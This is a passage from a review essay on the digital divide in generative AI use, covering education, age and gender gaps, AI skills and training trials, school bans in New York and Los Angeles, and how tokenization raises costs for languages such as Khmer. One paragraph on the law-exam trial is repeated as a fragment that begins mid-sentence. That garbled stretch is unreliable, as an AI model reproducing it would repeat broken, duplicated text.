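Research from the United States seems to contradict Watanabe. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on a 1984 government survey that asked people whether they used a computer for their job. The education gaps in the two surveys were very similar.

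| Workers' education | AI at work, 2024 | Computer at work, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |

Bick and colleagues compare technologies by the time since their first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT in 2022 for AI and the IBM PC in 1981 for computers. Watanabe's objection to this method applies to overall use, because AI spread faster than the internet and was therefore further along its S-curve at the same age. About 20% of Americans were online two years after the internet's commercial launch, while 39.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch (45% in the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*).

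For use at work, however, timing makes little difference, because AI and computers had reached almost the same level of use at a similar age. In 2024, 26.5% of American workers used AI for their jobs, and in 1984, 25% used a computer. This is close to the kind of comparison that Watanabe recommends.

The findings are compatible because Watanabe compares AI with the internet, while Bick and colleagues compare it with the office computer. If the internet spread more unequally than the computer did, AI's gap can be as large as the computer's and still smaller than the internet's.

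Employers paid for office computers, and people's jobs largely determined whether they used one. Going online at home in 2003 usually meant buying a computer and a subscription. By 2025 most Europeans already had a device and a connection, and they could try a chatbot for free. Bick and colleagues suggest that low costs help explain why 33.7% of Americans used AI outside their jobs in 2024, compared with only about 5% who used a computer at home in 1984.

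The populations also differ. Watanabe's main comparison includes pensioners, who in the 2000s were both less educated than younger people and less likely to be online. Including them widens the education gap in internet use, an effect that would not appear in a survey of workers. So AI use may be more equal than early internet use was across the whole population, while AI use at work may still depend on education about as much as computer use did.

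### Age

Eurostat has only one year of data on AI use, so it cannot show whether gaps are shrinking, but Americans have answered similar questions twice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the breakdown by age.

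| Age | Chatbot use, 2024 | Chatbot use, 2026 | Daily use, 2026 | Reads AI search summaries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 38% |

People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the youngest adults, and they are at least as likely to use a chatbot every day. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 points in both years. The odds ratio between them fell from about 9.0 to 6.5, so older people may be catching up slightly, but sampling error could explain the change, and Pew also changed its question wording.

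The figures for ChatGPT alone are a further sign of normalisation. Over the past year, its use grew in every age group except the under-30s, 61% of whom use it. If use is levelling off in this leading group while it continues to rise in the others, the gaps will shrink. But young people may have moved to other chatbots.

The age gap also depends on how people encounter AI. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 23% use a chatbot, but 38% read the AI summaries that appear above search results. These summaries require no account or new habit. A survey limited to chatbots will understate older people's contact with AI, although reading a summary gives them far less control over what the AI does than using a chatbot.

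Older people also have fewer occasions to use AI. Eurostat found that 62% of AI users aged 16 to 24 used it for formal education, and more than half of those aged 25 to 64 used it for work. Most people over 65 have neither coursework nor a job, so some of the age gap would remain even if they were as willing and able to use AI as younger people.

### Gender

Studies up to 2024 found that men used AI more than women almost everywhere. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, by Otis, Cranney and colleagues, combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and described the gap as "nearly universal". eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reported that women's odds of using generative AI were 22% lower than men's in the 12 studies that allowed the calculation.

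Differences in occupation do not fully explain the gender gap in AI use. In SHRM's *How to address the AI adoption gender gap*, the economist Anders Humlum describes a Danish survey that found an average gap of 20 percentage points in ChatGPT use between men and women in the same occupation.

The gap has narrowed since then, though not evenly. Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning updated the worldwide review in 2026 with 76 sources from more than 100 countries. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women in the pooled studies used AI, making men's rate 22% higher. That figure mixes older and newer studies. The relative gap shrank over time but has remained at about 16% since early 2025. The EU's 2025 rates of 35% for men and 30% for women fit this estimate.

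In the United States, the gender gap in overall AI use has almost closed. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, up from 39% and 28% in 2024. For ChatGPT, the figure is 44% for both men and women.

Men still use chatbots more often than women do. In 2026, 27% of American men and 20% of women used them daily, a ratio of 1.35. The ratio for any use was similar in 2024, at 1.39.

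Supporters of stratification can argue that the divide has moved from access to frequency of use, as van Dijk would predict. Supporters of normalisation can reply that daily use is spreading later than occasional use, so its gap should close later too. Data from 2027 or 2028 should help settle the question. If daily use keeps rising among both sexes while the ratio stays near 1.35, the normalisation account will look weaker.

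The gender gap is also wider for some of the less common products. Pew found that 9% of American men and 4% of women used Claude, and that men were also more likely to use Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Ethier reports that in the worldwide web-traffic data, women spend less time on AI sites than men, and that the gap is widening for frontier products. Men and women can therefore use ChatGPT equally even where men use the newest or most specialised tools more.

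The gender gap in AI use may be changing differently in personal use and at work. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found in two survey waves that men's lead in frequent personal use grew from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while their lead in frequent use at work shrank from 3.5 to 2.2 points. Women's personal use still grew faster than men's in relative terms, so that gap widened only in percentage points. At work, the gap narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. One possible reason for the narrowing at work is that employers give people tools and tasks they would not have sought out themselves.

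It is unclear why a gender gap remains. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a German study in which a gap of 8% remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, work, skills and attitudes. The history of office computers suggests that the gap has little to do with the machines themselves. Bick and colleagues note that in 1984 American women were more likely than men to use a computer at work, because so many were secretaries.

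### Regions within the United States

Anthropic calculates its usage index for American states as well as countries. It originally estimated that all states would reach roughly equal Claude use per person in two to five years if they kept converging at the observed pace. With data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate to five to nine years.

Claude use per person is still converging across US states. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of population-adjusted use in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. If use per person were equal everywhere, five states would account for about 10%. Nearly a third of the excess over that level disappeared in six months, while use across countries became slightly more concentrated.

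Adding three months of data roughly doubled the estimated time to parity, so neither range is a dependable forecast. Full parity may not be the right expectation, since Anthropic finds higher use in states with more knowledge workers, and a state with many software companies will probably continue to use more AI than one that depends on farming. Only 6% of American adults in Pew's survey use Claude, so the index may also miss patterns among the much larger number who use ChatGPT.

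Still, the contrast between states and countries fits the evidence on infrastructure. Americans in low-use and high-use states mostly share a language and have access to the same internet connections and payment methods. Once people share these conditions, AI seems able to spread to new places fairly quickly.

### People who see no need for AI

Whether the gaps eventually close depends on whether people who do not use AI now start using it. When Eurostat asked European non-users for their main reason, 64% said they did not need it. Another 14% did not know how to use it, 9% did not know such tools existed, and 7% had privacy or security concerns.

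American non-users gave similar answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten cited a lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use chatbots. Only 21% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of them started and no current users stopped, chatbot use would rise from 49% to about 60% of adults.

These answers are a poor guide to future use. Many people who were offline around 2000 also said they would refuse a connection, yet nearly everyone in high-income countries is now online. Many came to need the internet as banks, employers and public offices moved their services there. Something similar could happen with AI, which would raise use most among groups that now see no reason to try it.

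Lack of interest in AI is also unlikely to be spread evenly. A graduate in an office can see colleagues save time with AI, while a machinery operator may never see anyone use it at work. Van Dijk counts motivation as part of access, so even a gap caused by people choosing not to use AI can be a form of stratification.

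## Skills and kinds of use

If AI follows the second-level pattern, people with more education, money and helpful colleagues will learn to use a chatbot faster than others with the same access. They will also use it more for work and study, which sociologists call "capital-enhancing" uses because they can raise a person's income or knowledge.

### The skills AI requires

The participants in Hargittai's 2002 experiment had to operate a browser and find the right page. Someone who found the tax form on a government site could be fairly sure it was the right one. A chatbot makes the search much easier, but users need other skills to choose suitable tasks, give instructions and check the answers.

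In 2005, a tenant who wanted to dispute a rent increase would have had to find the housing authority's website and understand the rules on it. With a chatbot, she first has to judge whether it is reliable enough for a legal question. She then has to mention the city, the date of the lease and the size of the increase, because the answer depends on them, and check that the law in the answer exists. Some respondents to the Italian survey in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* had received references to legal articles that did not exist.

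A chatbot's answer usually lacks the clues to reliability that a web page offers, such as a named author. To check it, the reader needs some knowledge of the subject or the patience to look for a second source.

### What surveys show about AI skills

Researchers usually measure "AI literacy", the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI, by asking people to rate themselves. About 75% of AI literacy studies focus on students or educational settings, according to *Bridging the AI Divide* (Mondragon, Ivette and colleagues, 2026).

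The Italian survey covered 1,906 adults, with graduates heavily overrepresented. Respondents rated six statements about their skills on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Chatbot users averaged only 0.06 on the statement that they had a good knowledge of AI language tools, and non-users averaged −0.99. About half of the users and three quarters of the non-users had never had any training, even from an online tutorial.

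Users aged 65 and over were the least confident that they could recognise errors, averaging −0.10 compared with 0.54 among those aged 18 to 34. Yet they looked up facts with chatbots more often than the youngest users did, after the researchers accounted for education, income, training and other differences. If their self-ratings are accurate, older users are the least able to catch errors when looking up facts, a use in which undetected errors do real damage.

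In *Who Did AI Leave Behind?*, Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 500 people in Croatia. Only 28% agreed that they knew enough about tools like ChatGPT, while 42% disagreed. On a five-point scale, people aged 15 to 24 rated their knowledge at 3.37 and people aged 55 and over at 2.37. The gap was wider between people who often used AI (3.37) and people who never did (1.98).

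Čavar and colleagues conclude from this that practice divides Croatians more than social position does. Their evidence is limited because they tested gender, age and place of residence but not education or income, the two characteristics that most research on the digital divide starts with. They also surveyed people at only one point in time, so they can't show whether practice makes people confident or confidence leads people to practise more.

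Self-ratings are an especially poor guide to differences between men and women. In Italy, training was associated with a smaller rise in self-rated skill among women than among men. In Croatia, men were more likely than women to say they would struggle without help, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age and frequency of use. Neither survey tested respondents' skills.

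People with the same access and similar schooling can still differ in their AI skills. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 301 undergraduates at Nanjing University, which teaches AI across its curriculum, and found that students in the core science departments reported higher AI literacy than students in the humanities and social sciences. Their questionnaire had a scale for "evaluating" AI content, but it mainly concerned how well students kept their knowledge of AI up to date, so a student could score highly on it and still fail to notice a made-up reference.

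### Does practice improve results?

Anthropic studied conversations with Claude from one week in February 2026 instead of using self-ratings. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

Experienced users might bring easier tasks, so Anthropic also compared people within the same narrow category of request, such as financial analysis of specific companies. The gap fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also accounted for the Claude model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, the gap rose slightly, to about 4 points, so these differences had made the gap look smaller.

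The comparison still can't show that practice caused the gap. People who signed up early may have been better at this kind of work from the start. Many were probably programmers, and a programmer may write clearer instructions than a newcomer even for the same task.

The experienced group also excludes people who gave up on Claude, which can raise its average success rate even if nobody improves. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 65%, and these rates never change. If all of the first half but only a quarter of the second half are still using Claude six months later, the remaining users average 68%, which is 3 points higher than the newcomers' average.

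Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It could see whether users seemed to get what they asked for, but usually not whether, for example, a manager found a mistake in the resulting report the next day. Experienced users may also write in ways that make success easier for Claude to recognise, such as by stating clearly what they want.

The same objections apply to Anthropic's findings on kinds of use. Experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. People who had signed up a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. The types of request with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the newest users included haikus, sports scores and food for a party. A second-level divide would produce this pattern, but so would specialists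 signing up before everyone else.

How long the gap lasts depends on its cause. If people improve through practice, latecomers can catch up, as long as the benefits of practice eventually level off. If the gap comes from education or occupation, it will remain even after everyone has had years of practice. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by following the same people from their first week, including those who stop using Claude, and having someone other than Claude judge the results.

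### What people use AI for

Madeleine Daepp and Isaac Slaughter's *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* is the largest international comparison of what people use generative AI for. They analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, and up to 20 conversations from each user. They excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study people who had found some use for the chatbot.

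An AI model then sorted the conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. It first summarised all of a user's conversations, then used the summary to help classify each one. This helps with ambiguous cases, such as a question about photosynthesis, which could come from a pupil or a curious adult. The model agreed with one of the two human reviewers on 74% of a test set, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other (70%).

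In two thirds of the countries, most users used the chatbot mainly for schooling. The share who did so tended to be higher in poorer countries (its rank correlation with national income per person was −0.64), while the share who used it mainly for leisure tended to be higher in richer countries (+0.69).

This appears to reverse the pattern of the early internet, when disadvantaged people used it more for entertainment and advantaged people more for work and information. But the internet studies compared social groups, while Daepp and Slaughter compared countries. Both patterns could hold if AI users in poor countries are mostly the better-educated citizens. Some evidence suggests that the older pattern persists among AI users. The Italian researchers cite a 2025 study by Elisa Bassignana and colleagues in which users of lower socioeconomic status reported more use of chatbots for entertainment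 than users of higher status did.

Daepp and Slaughter suggest that the difference between countries may come from who adopted AI first. If students are usually among the earliest users, they will make up a larger share of users where AI has spread less. For example, if students are 60% of users in one country and 30% in another, schooling will look twice as important in the first even if students in both countries behave identically. Poorer countries also have younger populations, so even a representative sample would contain more students there. The study period also included the long summer holidays in Europe and North America, which probably reduced the use of AI for schooling in many rich countries.

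The mix of uses can change quickly as a product spreads. In Anthropic's data, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use in the Claude app between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because more casual users were signing up. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of holidays.

A larger share of students can't explain everything, because it should have made paid work less common in poorer countries, and paid work was also more common there (a correlation of −0.38). Another of Daepp and Slaughter's explanations fits this better. People in rich countries may have used other chatbots, including subscription ones, for paid work and kept the free one for leisure, while people in poor countries, who were less able to pay, may have used the free one for everything. People in poorer countries may also have had more need of help with study and work.

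The researchers could not tell how much each explanation contributes, because they did not know users' ages, occupations or other subscriptions. The data are more than two years old and predate large improvements in the models, so they describe an early phase of adoption. Researchers could test the early-adopter explanation by checking whether the share of use that is for schooling falls within a country as more people there start to use AI.

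A conversation with an AI about schoolwork doesn't necessarily build a pupil's knowledge. A pupil who asks for an explanation of fractions and one who copies out a finished essay both count as using AI for schooling. This makes it harder to separate beneficial uses of AI from other uses than it was to separate job sites from online games.

In the Italian survey, graduates directed 60% of their chatbot activities to work or study, compared with 44% among other users. People who had received training used chatbots more often for learning, creative ideas, and writing and editing than people who had not. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they used chatbots for leisure or to look up facts. These results fit the second-level prediction, although people who already wanted to use AI at work may have been the ones who sought training.

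Women in the survey used chatbots for fewer kinds of activity than men, but a larger share of their activities concerned work or study (60%, compared with 52% for men). Whether men or women rank higher therefore depends on whether AI use is measured by its variety or by how purposeful it is.

### Do easier tools remove the need for skill?

The second-level divide may matter less for AI if the technology keeps getting easier to use. People can already give instructions in ordinary sentences, and a good chatbot asks for missing details. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, need even less guidance. An agent could ask the tenant from the earlier example for her lease, find the local rules and draft the letter, even if she didn't know how to write a good prompt.

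Anthropic (2026) reported in June that people delegate much more to Claude Code, its agent for programming and other computer work, than to its chat products. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

This shows that the tool can work with very little instruction, but a beginner might not get an equally good article. Claude Code's users tend to be technical, and some may have spent hours preparing the instructions and files that made one prompt enough. Valuable work in the chat products still takes a lot of human effort too. Users took about 1.5 times as many turns in conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations as in those about tasks from the lowest-paid third.

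In an experiment reported in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant narrowed the gap between more and less educated people on a business task, although the underlying differences in skill remained.

Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, argues that inequality will come to depend on how people judge AI's answers. Earlier information systems mostly retrieved material that someone had written, so people differed in whether they could reach it and find what they needed. Generative AI produces new material, often without an identifiable source. As access spreads and prompting gets easier, people will still differ in whether they question the output, compare it with other sources and recognise its limits. Morisco assumes that more educated people will do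 this more often, while less educated people will accept more of what they read. The knowledge gap would then persist even if everyone had the same AI.

This argument could be stronger for agents. A person who exchanges 13 messages with a chatbot has many chances to notice a misunderstanding, but one who gives an agent a single prompt and receives a finished article has to find any mistakes at the end, when there is more to check.

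But Morisco presents no data, and acknowledges that education is a simplified explanation that leaves out prior knowledge and digital skills. He also does not distinguish between AI systems or kinds of task, though the need for judgement varies a lot between them. Users can check a program by running tests, and a chatbot's answers are easier to check if it links to its sources. If models make fewer mistakes, uncritical users will suffer from them less often, although they may also become less careful.

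An experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) supports the first half of Morisco's argument better than the second. Anand and Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models. All then took an exam.

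The students who gained most from ChatGPT had high "AI interaction competence", meaning that they could write precise prompts, filter and verify the answers, and refine them over several rounds. Morisco would expect this skill to matter. Students' grades and previous knowledge of the subject did not predict who gained. However, the students were all at the same university, so the experiment can't show how the benefit would differ between graduates and people who left school at 16.

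Anand and Idan are also unclear about how they measured this competence. They list it among students' self-ratings from before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and that students did not rate it. Because the exam was about language models, students who understood chatbots well may have had an advantage in the subject as well as in using the tool.

### Does training help?

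If AI skills can be taught cheaply, the second-level divide should be easier to close than a gap in schooling or income. The best evidence on this comes from trials that randomly assign people to receive either AI access alone or access plus training.

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on identifying the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, another could use a language model if they wished, and the third group had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Of the students with access, 26% of the untrained group and 41% of the trained group used the model. Access without training did not improve scores, but the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group with access, or about a third of a letter grade.

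Chen and Bao think training worked mainly by persuading more students to use the model, though they stress that their estimates are imprecise. Training raised use by 15 percentage points. If those additional users accounted for the whole improvement of 0.27 grade points, they must have gained an average of about 1.8 points (0.27 divided by 0.15), or around two letter grades. It is more likely that training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or that chance exaggerated the result.

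The law exam trial is unusually informative because students could choose whether to use AI. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas and colleagues argue that most experiments don't show who chooses to use AI, how much or how well, because they assign people to use it on a task chosen by the researchers. In this trial, three quarters of the untrained students with access to the model did not use it.

 argue that most experiments miss the question of who chooses to use AI, how much and how well, because they assign people to use it on a task the researchers have picked. In the law exam, three quarters of the untrained students with access left the model alone.

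*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a 2026 review, covers two further trials, and Anand and Idan also tested a form of guidance. The results vary widely. Two are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far scores typically spread around the average.

| Subject | Participants | Help given | Access alone | Access plus help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law exam | 164 | Ten minutes of training | No gain over no AI | 0.27 grade points above access alone |
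| Language models | Beginners among 179 | A roadmap of topics | 38% of points | 45% of points |
| Construction engineering | 95 | A framework for writing prompts | 0.09 SD above no AI | 0.86 SD above no AI |
| Esperanto | 572 | Brief written guidance | 0.04 SD above no AI | 0.12 SD below no AI |

The largest of these trials found no benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes how Franco and colleagues gave students at the University of Nottingham a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. Neither group with ChatGPT differed reliably from the group without it, and both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions. The construction trial found a very large benefit, but it had only 95 students in three groups, so its estimate could be far off.

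The trials also measured different things. The law students could use AI during the exam, so training could help by improving the work they did with it. The Esperanto and construction students took their tests without AI, so guidance could help only if it made them learn more beforehand. A short lesson in prompting may be enough to improve the work students do with AI but too little to improve how much they learn.

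Anand and Idan's roadmap listed what beginners should study and in what order. It seemed to help students with weak AI skills most and reduced the spread of scores, although the evidence for both the average gain and this pattern was weak. Another group of beginners had to study for an extra hour a day and did no better than those without the extra hour. This suggests that practice alone may not be enough for people who don't know what to ask.

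None of these trials shows whether training narrows gaps between social groups. All the participants were students, and the trials followed them for a few days at most. Outside a trial, the people who most need training may also be the least likely to get it. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, reports that a sizeable share of American workers consider AI training important, but those who rely on an employer for it need one that uses AI.

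Free access to language models doesn't remove all the obstacles students face in using them. *Accessible, but Not Adopted* (2026) studies low-income American students who are the first in their families to attend college. They have access to the models but don't use them in depth because they lack time, money and contacts who can help. Van Dijk's theory treats a lack of these same resources as a cause of the older digital divide.

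### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

Schools could teach AI skills to children whose parents can't. But in September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's one-year moratorium covers children from the programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. It affects around 600,000 children, roughly two thirds of the district's students, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Los Angeles removed access to generative AI on district-issued devices for students of all ages.

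The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access* reports that a limited number of New York's older students will still have controlled access to AI for specific purposes, including compulsory lessons in AI literacy and monitored trials of selected tools.

Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later, according to Tech Policy Press. A ban is harder to enforce now because generative AI is part of so many other products. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Google shows AI summaries above its search results by default, and that Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them. Some translation tools for pupils learning English and some programs that read text aloud also use generative AI. A strict ban could therefore take useful help away from already disadvantaged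 pupils.

The bans may also shift the learning of AI skills from school to the home, because Los Angeles can control its own laptops but not a family's computer or phone. That could widen the gap Trucano described between children who have someone to help them with technology and children who have only the technology. Lessons at school would give both groups the same teachers, while a ban leaves each child with whatever help there is at home.

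Supporters of the bans reply that nobody knows whether early use of AI is good for children. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor whom Klein interviewed, points out that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that it raises privacy problems. She hopes a pause will give schools time to work out what safe products look like. If heavy use of chatbots turns out to harm learning, the children who use them most at home could be the ones who fall behind.

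The bans are too recent to have produced any results. New York's moratorium applies only through eighth grade, so researchers could eventually test pupils on either side of the cut-off to see whether AI skills depend more on parents' education among the pupils it covers.

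## How language changes the service people receive

Two people with the same app and skill can receive different service, because chatbots work better and cost less to run in some languages than in others. This may be one reason so few Cambodians who are online use AI.

### Training text and tokens

Language models learn from huge collections of writing, mostly from the web. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly half of all web content is in English, the native language of about 5% of people. Spanish, French and Mandarin each have roughly a tenth as much. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none, and researchers call these "low-resource" languages. A model trained on little text in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, has little from which to learn the grammar or facts recorded only in Khmer, so its answers are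 weaker.

A shortage of text in a language also affects how a model processes that language. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. To build one, developers typically start with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly join the pair that occurs together most often in a sample. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample remain split into several. Users of those languages need more tokens for the same content, so they pay more, wait longer and reach usage limits sooner. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number it needs in English.

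The writing system also affects how many tokens a text needs. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Chinese character three. But Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, uses Latin letters and still needs many more tokens than English, perhaps because of its tone marks and dots. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that with GPT-4o's tokenizer, programming lessons needed 2.37 times as many tokens in Yoruba as in English, compared with 1.56 times in Bengali, which uses a non-Latin script.

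### One sentence in English and Khmer

For *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 sentences from English news stories and in professional translations of them. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 family produced 51,860 tokens for the English text, or about 26 per sentence. The Khmer translation took 3.24 times as many, or about 84 per sentence.

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual models, lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens. The table uses that price and an assumed output speed of 100 tokens per second.

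| | English | Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in an average sentence | 26 | 84 |
| Cost of a thousand ten-sentence replies | $7.80 | $25 |
| Time to write one such reply | 2.6 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Sentences that fit in a 128,000-token memory | 4,900 | 1,500 |

The last row concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A Cambodian lawyer could fit less than a third as much of a contract into it as an English-speaking lawyer could. Users of a free app don't pay by the token, but they may reach their usage limits sooner. The example leaves out the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. If a model reasons in English regardless of the user's language, the real differences in cost and time are smaller.

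The premium depends heavily on the model. For Khmer, it is 2.43 with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.32 with the tokenizer from Mistral, a French company. Mistral's tokenizer would split the same sentence into almost 390 tokens. Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies. Serval found that recent Claude models split the English sentences into about 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers split them into 52,000 to 54,000.

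Long tasks can increase the difference in cost. Serval simulated an agent that sends its whole history back to the model at every step, using Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double for requests of more than 200,000 tokens. With a premium of 1.41, the French version passed that threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those two points, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. With Gemma 3's premium for Khmer, the agent would pass the threshold at step 17. Providers can reduce these costs by storing the repeated text, which was not included in the simulation.

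### Is the gap with English closing?

On exam questions, the gap between English and other languages has almost disappeared for the best models. Early models' scores varied widely by language. On one translated test, OpenAI found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language of government. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives current scores on translated multiple-choice questions as a percentage of each model's English score. The table compares them with Anthropic's figures for two models from 2025.

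| Language | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 96.9% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 97.4% |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 99.4% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 99.2% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 98.5% | 52.7% | 87.0% |

Anthropic changed the questions between the two years, so small differences mean little, but the gains in Swahili and Yoruba are probably too large for that to explain. The remaining gap depends on which model people use. Switching from Fable to Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, lowers scores relative to English by 11.5 points in Yoruba and 2.1 in Japanese. Even so, Haiku 5.5 does better in Yoruba than Anthropic's flagship did in 2025.

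Percentages like these can make a model look more equal across languages than it is, because once it answers nearly every question correctly in English, its scores can still rise in other languages but hardly at all in English. Simple gaps in points can also make a strong model look less equal than a weak one. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind compared a small Gemma 3 model with a large one. The gap between English and other languages was 2.7 points for the small model and 6.4 for the large one, but only because the small model got so many English questions wrong that its scores in other languages could not fall much lower.

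They therefore asked each model the same question ten times in each language and estimated how its success rate in other languages varied with its success rate in English. A score of 100 means a model does as well in other languages as in English. The small Gemma model scored 58 and the large one 77. By this measure, models have clearly improved over time, and two of the three tests are nearly solved, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge and reasoning.

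Other kinds of work show larger gaps. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate texts through a series of languages and back. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 93.0 in high-resource languages and 79.4 in low-resource ones. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8.

AI agents also do worse outside English. For *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) at Meta translated tasks on a simulated phone, such as managing emails and calendars, into ten languages. Seven models' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in those languages than in English, even with three attempts at each task. The researchers attribute 55% of the gap to the models and the rest to faulty translation and grading, so the true gap may be nearer 5 to 10 points.

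The ten languages included Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text for models to learn from. Some of the worst errors came from missing grammatical clues. Japanese often doesn't mark plurals, for example, so an agent told to delete an email might delete several. A Japanese speaker might have phrased the request more clearly than a machine translation did, so it is harder to say how much real users are affected. The tests also predate the newest models.

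### Do people use AI less when it handles their language badly?

Misra and colleagues found that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025 in countries where low-resource languages predominate, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for GDP per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, they estimated that language accounted for 2.1 percentage points of this 11.4-point difference (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8).

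They describe this as a shortfall of about 20% because the 2.1-point gap is about a fifth of the 10.0% who used AI in their model. The gap is about 17% of the 12.1% they would have expected to use AI without the language barrier. They found no clear change in the gap between 2024 and 2025.

The estimate is fragile. The researchers gave more weight to well-served countries that otherwise resembled the low-resource ones, but so few of these existed that the comparison group carried only as much information as about 21 countries. Two of the three other methods they tried gave intervals that just included zero.

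The classification of countries is also rough because it gives each country a single dominant language. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, although many people there speak little French. Benin is classed as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is the official language of both. Errors like these usually make a real difference look smaller, so the effect of language could be larger than 2.1 points.

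The measure of AI use could bias the result the other way. Microsoft's usage shares depend partly on how many computers a country has, and Misra and colleagues did not adjust for this separately. If countries with low-resource languages have fewer computers than others with the same income, the formula for these shares will produce some of the gap.

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter studied the languages people chose in Copilot conversations in 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of people who know English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller. Most languages in which models scored below about 65% on a standard test appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. African languages, in which models averaged 41.3%, were almost absent.

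People may have switched to English because the chatbot was poor in their own language. But early users in Asia and Africa were probably better educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. Both explanations could be true, and in either case people who knew no English were the least likely to benefit. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the pattern may now be weaker.

### Did better Japanese bring more users?

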